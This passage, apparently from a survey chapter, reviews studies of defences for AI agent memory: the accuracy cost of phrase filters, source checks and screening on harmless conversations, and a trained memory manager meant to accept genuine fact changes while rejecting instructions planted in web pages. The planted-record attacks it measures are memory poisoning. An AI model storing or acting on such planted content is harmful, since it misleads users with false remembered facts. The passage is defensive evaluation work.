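Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence also needs testing when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on 255 questions about five long conversations and repeated each run three times:

| Defence | What it checks | Extra tokens (%) | Items blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Suspicious phrases in each message | 0 | 0 |
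| Source check | Whether the user wrote the message | 0 | 0 |
| Screening by a language model | Each new message | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Filter on retrieved records | Each record before the model reads it | 3.0 | 2.2 |

None of them caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. The source check could not have made a mistake, because the conversations didn't include source information and the program treated every message as the user's own.

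The filter withheld at least one retrieved record on 14.9 percent of questions. Reviewers examined 50 of the dropped records and found a good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant, but the agent answered correctly without the filter and wrongly with it in only three of those cases. Dropping the only note that mentions an allergy could do far more harm, yet it would barely change average accuracy.

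The filter judged each record without seeing the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, but did not test this.

Screening new messages appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changed the records that the memory extracted from later messages, so the comparison was between two different memories. Rebuilding a memory can also raise accuracy by chance. On one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points with the source check, even though the check had blocked nothing.

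An earlier version of the study reported that the filter on retrieved records lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But that version used different models for the defended and undefended agents, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Accepting changes and rejecting attacks

A defence that makes memory harder to change can also preserve stale values. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study stale values and attacks together in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*. The agent should store the new city when a user reports moving to Seoul, but when a web page contains a planted instruction, it should store only useful facts from the page. Both behaviours need testing, because a memory that accepts everything passes a test of changed facts and one that never changes passes a test of attacks.

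Their agent has two models. A small one, the manager, edits the memory and selects up to eight records for each question, and a larger one answers from those records. The larger model might answer correctly from general knowledge even if the memory is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a measure called evidence-conditioned accuracy. For one question, it is

$$\text{ECA} = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer is correct}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[C \subseteq S]$$

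where $C$ is the set of records that the answer needs and $S$ is the set that the manager selected. Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the needed information is missing from the memory, or the relevant records include an outdated or planted one, the question scores 0 even when the answer is right. The score for a category is the average over its questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained the manager on 400 artificial histories, all built around 41 turns of one conversation. They inserted changes, attacks and ordinary remarks, and taught the manager how to handle each. After a change, it adds the new value and marks the old one as valid until the date of the change. The results for the small model Qwen3-4B, in percent, were:

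| Manager | ECA, ordinary questions | ECA, changed facts | ECA, attacks | Attacks with a planted record selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 92.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.4 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 70.2 |
| A-MEM | 50.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| After training | 57.3 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 |

Training improved all three kinds of score, and did the same with two other small models. A-MemGuard raised the score on attacks from 5.0 to 21.3 but lowered the score on ordinary questions from 40.6 to 33.3. A-MEM answered 66 percent of the attacked questions correctly even though the selected records included a planted one every time, which is why the measure includes a check of the records.

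The trained manager is still far from reliable. On the attack test, which has only 47 questions, it selected a planted record in 28 (59.6 percent). It met the standard on fewer than a third of the questions about changed facts. The same process generated both the training data and the test data. A program also forced the trained manager's output into the required format but not the untrained manager's, whose unreadable outputs counted as failures. Some of the gain may come from that difference.

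The source of a message may also have made the task easier, because the changes came from people talking about themselves, while the attacks came through text the user had not written, such as search results and web pages. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their manager with a simple source-based rule like the one in SAFE-Mem. Such a rule would fail for hospital laboratory reports, which contain real changes but are not written by the patient.

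Training raised the manager's score on each of eight further benchmarks. The gain was large on LongMemEval, from 36.7 to 61.7 percent, but at most 3.7 points on three others. One of those three was FactConsolidation, where Zhao and colleagues found that Mem0 scored 76.0 percent and the trained manager 28.0. In that benchmark, a later statement replaces an earlier one without any mention of a change. Mem0 tends to overwrite old facts with new ones, which suits such questions, but a false statement planted by an attacker can look exactly like a real update.
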